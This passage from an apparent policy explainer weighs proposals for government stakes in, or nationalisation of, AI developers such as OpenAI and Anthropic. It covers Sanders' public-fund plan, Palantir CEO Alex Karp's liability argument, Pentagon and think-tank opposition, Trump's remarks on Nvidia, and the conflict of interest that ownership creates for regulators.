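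Sanders expects a fund of nearly $7 trillion to pay out 5 percent a year, which is about $350 billion, or more than $1,000 per person. OpenAI and Anthropic are losing money, so unless larger technology companies paid very high dividends, the fund would have to sell shares and gradually give up its votes. The plan would also give one commission half the votes at every leading developer. The commission could use them to enforce common safety limits, but a president with a friendly Senate could fill it with loyalists. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* gives the bill virtually no chance of passing and notes that Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which Sanders admires, caps its stake in any company at 10 percent.

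A few commentators want full public ownership. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, calls on the American left to expropriate AI companies with next to no compensation, because he considers them dangerous and thinks they are embedding themselves in the security state. The Fifth Amendment's requirement of just compensation is an obstacle to this proposal. According to Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026), Amodei and Altman have both asked for more government involvement, but neither has mentioned nationalisation. The article also reports that Italy's Five Star Movement wants "state-run artificial intelligence", and argues that private Italian or European companies could keep data under domestic control just as well.

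Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, suspects that AI developers secretly want the government to take them over. In NDTV's *Nationalise Us, Please*, he argues that a company facing unlimited liability for its models can escape it only by offering itself to the government. But a state can limit a company's liability without owning the company. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped what American nuclear plant operators could owe after an accident and required them to carry insurance, and most of the plants remained privately owned. However, a cap gives developers less reason to prevent the worst accidents, because they will never pay for them.

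Opposition also comes from inside the government. Emil Michael of the Pentagon said in September that he hoped the administration would neither nationalise AI companies nor take stakes in them, according to BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that every major technological revolution has brought calls for central control or public ownership. That history is a reason for caution about the latest calls, though few people regret that governments kept control of nuclear weapons.

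Trump has not decided whether the government will take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. When TIME asked him, he answered "I might". In late November he said it was "probably not too late" to acquire part of Nvidia. The company's board had just reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive after pressure from the White House. Trump personally holds Nvidia shares worth tens of millions of dollars, according to CBS News. A White House spokesman said outside institutions manage his investments independently.

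A public stake would also give the government a financial reason to regulate the companies leniently. If a safety rule cut OpenAI's value by 10 percent, or $140 billion, a government with 5 percent of the shares would lose $7 billion, and one with half of them would lose $70 billion. Holding the shares in a separate fund that has no contact with regulators would reduce this conflict, but the government would lose the influence over safety that Sanders wants from ownership. The administration bought its existing stakes without approval from Congress, and some Democrats have signalled that they want to investigate those stakes when they take control in January.
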